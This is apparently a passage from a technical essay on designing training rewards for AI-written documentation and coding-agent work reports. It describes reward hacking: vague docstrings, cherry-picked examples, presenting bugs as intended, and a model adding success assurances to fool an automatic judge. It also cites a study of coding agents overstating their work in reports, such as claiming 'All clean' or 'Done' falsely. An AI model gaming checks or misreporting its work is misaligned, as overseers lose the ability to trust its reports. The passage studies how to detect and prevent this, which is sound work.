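A model that documents code could use similar shortcuts, such as being vague. "Handles invalid sizes appropriately" can't be false, so it never loses points. The remedy is to write questions before the model starts, such as what `chunk` does with five items and a size of 2, or with a size of −1. A second model answers them from the docstring alone, and a program compares the answers with what the function does. The documenting model gets no points for a question its docstring doesn't answer, and loses points for a wrong answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a comparable method for general questions, with a list of facts prepared in advance and a penalty for excessive length. The fixed list of proof obligations follows the same principle, but Ma, Zhang and colleagues' main comparisons don't isolate its effect.

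Trivial claims are harder to exclude, because even a fixed list may consist mostly of facts that every draft gets right. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in rewards for writing code. For 53% of the programming problems in their training set, a model already passed more than 90% of the tests most of the time. Rewarding the share of tests passed sometimes gave worse results than rewarding only programs that passed every test.

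To see why, suppose a draft gets one point for each of 11 facts it includes about a function. Ten of the facts are easy, and each appears in 90% of drafts, while the one hard fact appears in 10%. The average score is then 9.1. A draft with the hard fact and eight easy ones scores 9, which is below average, so training makes it less likely, while a draft with all ten easy facts but not the hard one scores 10 and becomes more likely.

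Wang and colleagues give less weight to tests that the model usually passes, and reduce the weight further when many tests have similar pass rates. They combine this with a reward for passing every test. The share of problems solved at the first attempt was up to 8.83 percentage points higher than with other rewards. The same weighting could help with documentation, but it would favor facts that drafts often omit, which may be obscure rather than important. An attribution test like the one in DocAuth would remove claims that aren't specific to the function, but nobody seems to have used one as a training reward.

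A model can also choose convenient examples. If it earns a reward for every doctest that passes, it will learn to show `chunk` splitting four items into pairs and leave out an example with five. So the checker should choose the inputs, and only after the model has finished writing. Ma, Zhang and colleagues do something similar with a model that must supply missing annotations for a correct program. They hide intermediate facts from a known proof and test whether the model's annotations are strong enough to establish them. The hidden facts can't influence what the model writes, although it could still learn over many programs what kind of fact usually appears.

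If a program has a bug, a reward based on running it can also give full marks to documentation that presents the bug as normal behavior. "Returns an empty list if size is negative" is true of `chunk`, so it earns full marks, and a version that adds "by design" might too. The checker can discourage additions like "by design" by giving no credit for statements of intent unless they have a source, such as an issue report or a comment from the author. The model should also be able to report a suspected bug separately without losing points. There is little evidence about how well this would work in training. In an experiment described earlier, a prompt written to keep bugs out of docstrings only partly worked.

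If a reward simply adds a score for clarity to a score for truth, a well-written false docstring could outscore a clumsy true one. *ReCode* (2025) avoids this problem in code generation by counting a learned score for the quality of the model's reasoning only when the finished program passes its tests. A documentation reward could similarly count clarity only when no claim has failed a check.

Errors that the writer and the checker share are the hardest to remove. If both misread a function in the same way, the reward makes the misreading more common, just as generated tests and regenerated code can agree on a wrong assumption. Running the code helps, and so does using a checker built on a different model. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used one version of VeriScore for training and another, with different models, for evaluation. The gains remained, which suggests that they did not come only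 from fitting the models used in training to score the answers. But both versions follow the same method, and no person checked the answers.

A developer can detect this problem by having people read a random sample of docstrings that passed, at several points during training. If the checker's score keeps rising and the readers' score doesn't, the model is exploiting the checker. The sample has to be fairly large, because if 3% of the passing docstrings contain an error, readers who examine 100 of them have about a 5% chance of finding no errors.

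### Checking what agents say about their own work

The same approach can apply to statements about things other than a program's behaviour, such as those in the report a coding agent writes when it finishes a task. Many developers read this report instead of following every step. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 such reports from real conversations with developers. They called a claim unfaithful if the agent's own records contradicted it or did not support it. Of the reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more.

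An agent's report can be checked against the records of its work, just as documentation can be checked against the running program. The records include the commands the agent ran, the output it received and the files it changed. One agent reported "All clean" after running Biome, a tool that looks for faults in code. It had kept only the line of output that gave the number of files checked, which didn't establish that there were no errors, and a later run found one. Another agent merged two versions of a project, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the developer's pull request had not changed.

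In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. These overstatements resemble over-promises in documentation and often appeared beside accurate statements about real work. After questioning a claim, developers sent an average of 4.3 more messages to deal with it.

Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the records that preceded it, and looks for the kinds of error found in the earlier claims. For comparison, they gave the same model the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

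| | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.93% | 86.98% | 93.06% |
| Simple question | 78.75% | 59.71% | 80.42% |

Precision and recall refer to unfaithful claims, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims, and the published rates imply that 484 of them were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught 421 of these and wrongly flagged 42 of the 1,872 faithful ones. If only 5.7% of the claims had been unfaithful, its precision would have been about 70%. The researchers scored only alarms about claims they had already labelled, and they acknowledge that their labels and the detector may share some errors.

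FaithDetector wrongly rejects about 2% of faithful claims, which is low enough to use it in a reward that heavily penalizes rejected claims. But the researchers did not train a model with it, and they warn that an agent might learn to evade an imperfect detector. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that predicted the output of software tools learned to insert assurances of success. These raised its score from an automatic judge without making its predictions more accurate.

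Training a model on FaithDetector's false alarms could make it worse at reporting its work, even though they are occasional. One agent reported that installing packages with npm had created a file called `package-lock.json`, which npm normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. A model trained on such alarms might waste time confirming the obvious, or stop mentioning the file.

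Rewarding only the absence of false claims would also favour reports that leave things out. Yang and colleagues propose testing a reward on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate, and one that is too cautious. All three should get the same score for the work itself, but the accurate report should get the highest score for reporting. The same test would work for a documentation reward, using three docstrings for one function.

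Records aren't enough to check every claim in a report. In one case, an agent blamed a silent audio player on a particular component. A replacement design later worked, but that didn't show which part of the old one had failed. Whether a task is complete also depends on what the developer asked for, and requests can be as ambiguous as docstrings.

### Decisions that still need people

Some of the information in good documentation isn't in the program. Nothing in `chunk` shows that its purpose is to batch API requests. If the reward covers only claims that a program can check, the model gains nothing from stating the purpose and may learn to leave it out. When Arman and Molybog rewarded prompts for successful rebuilds, the instructions their search added were about code details, such as imports and exact values. One solution is to have a developer write or confirm the sentence about purpose,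 then prevent the model from changing it.

People also have to decide what to emphasise. A checker can confirm that `chunk` keeps the original order and that a negative size produces an empty list, but it can't determine which fact should come first. For a program that sends requests in groups, the warning about negative sizes may be the most important one in the docstring. Somebody who knows how people use the function should choose the questions that the docstring must answer and how much each counts. This takes less time than reviewing every draft, and the same questions can be used throughout training.

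Finally, when the text and the code disagree, people have to decide which to change. A model rewarded for matching the program will always change the text, even if the ValueError sentence in `chunk` describes what the developers wanted.
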